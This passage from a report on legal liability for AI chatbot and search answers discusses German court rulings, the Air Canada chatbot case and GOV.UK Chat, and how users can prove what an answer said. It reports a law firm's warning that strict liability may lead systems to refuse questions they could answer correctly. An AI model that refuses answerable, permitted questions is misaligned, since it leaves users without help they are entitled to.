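Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), a law firm's comparison of the rulings, finds the Berlin approach closer to how AI search works. It warns that treating every generated answer as the operator's own could encourage overly restrictive moderation. In practice, systems would decline to answer more questions, including some they would have answered correctly. The firm also thinks the duty to check an answer after a complaint could matter more to search companies than whose statement the answer is. It advises operators to track the sources behind each answer and to have a procedure for investigating complaints.

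The Canadian and German decisions do not bind British courts, and none of them involved a public body. A parent who lost money because of GOV.UK Chat's childcare answer would be closer to Moffatt's position than to the publishers'. But the tribunal based Air Canada's duty of care on its commercial relationship with a customer, and a free government service may not have such a relationship with its users.

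### Proving what the application wrote

Anyone who complains about an answer has to show what it was. Moffatt had kept a screenshot of the chatbot's reply. In Munich, Google disputed that the overviews had appeared as the publishers described, and the court relied on emails with copies attached and on a printed results page. A new search might have produced different text, because the application generates a new overview each time.

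A complete interaction log could settle such a dispute for either side, if it still exists. The tribunal decided Moffatt's case 15 months after the conversation, but GOV.UK Chat, for example, normally deletes conversations after 12 months.

The people in these cases also had unusually good ways of finding the error. The publishers knew that the claims about their own business were false, and Moffatt found out when the airline refused the refund. Someone who doesn't claim a benefit because a chatbot wrongly told them they were ineligible may never receive a refusal, so they may have no reason to recheck the answer or keep a copy.
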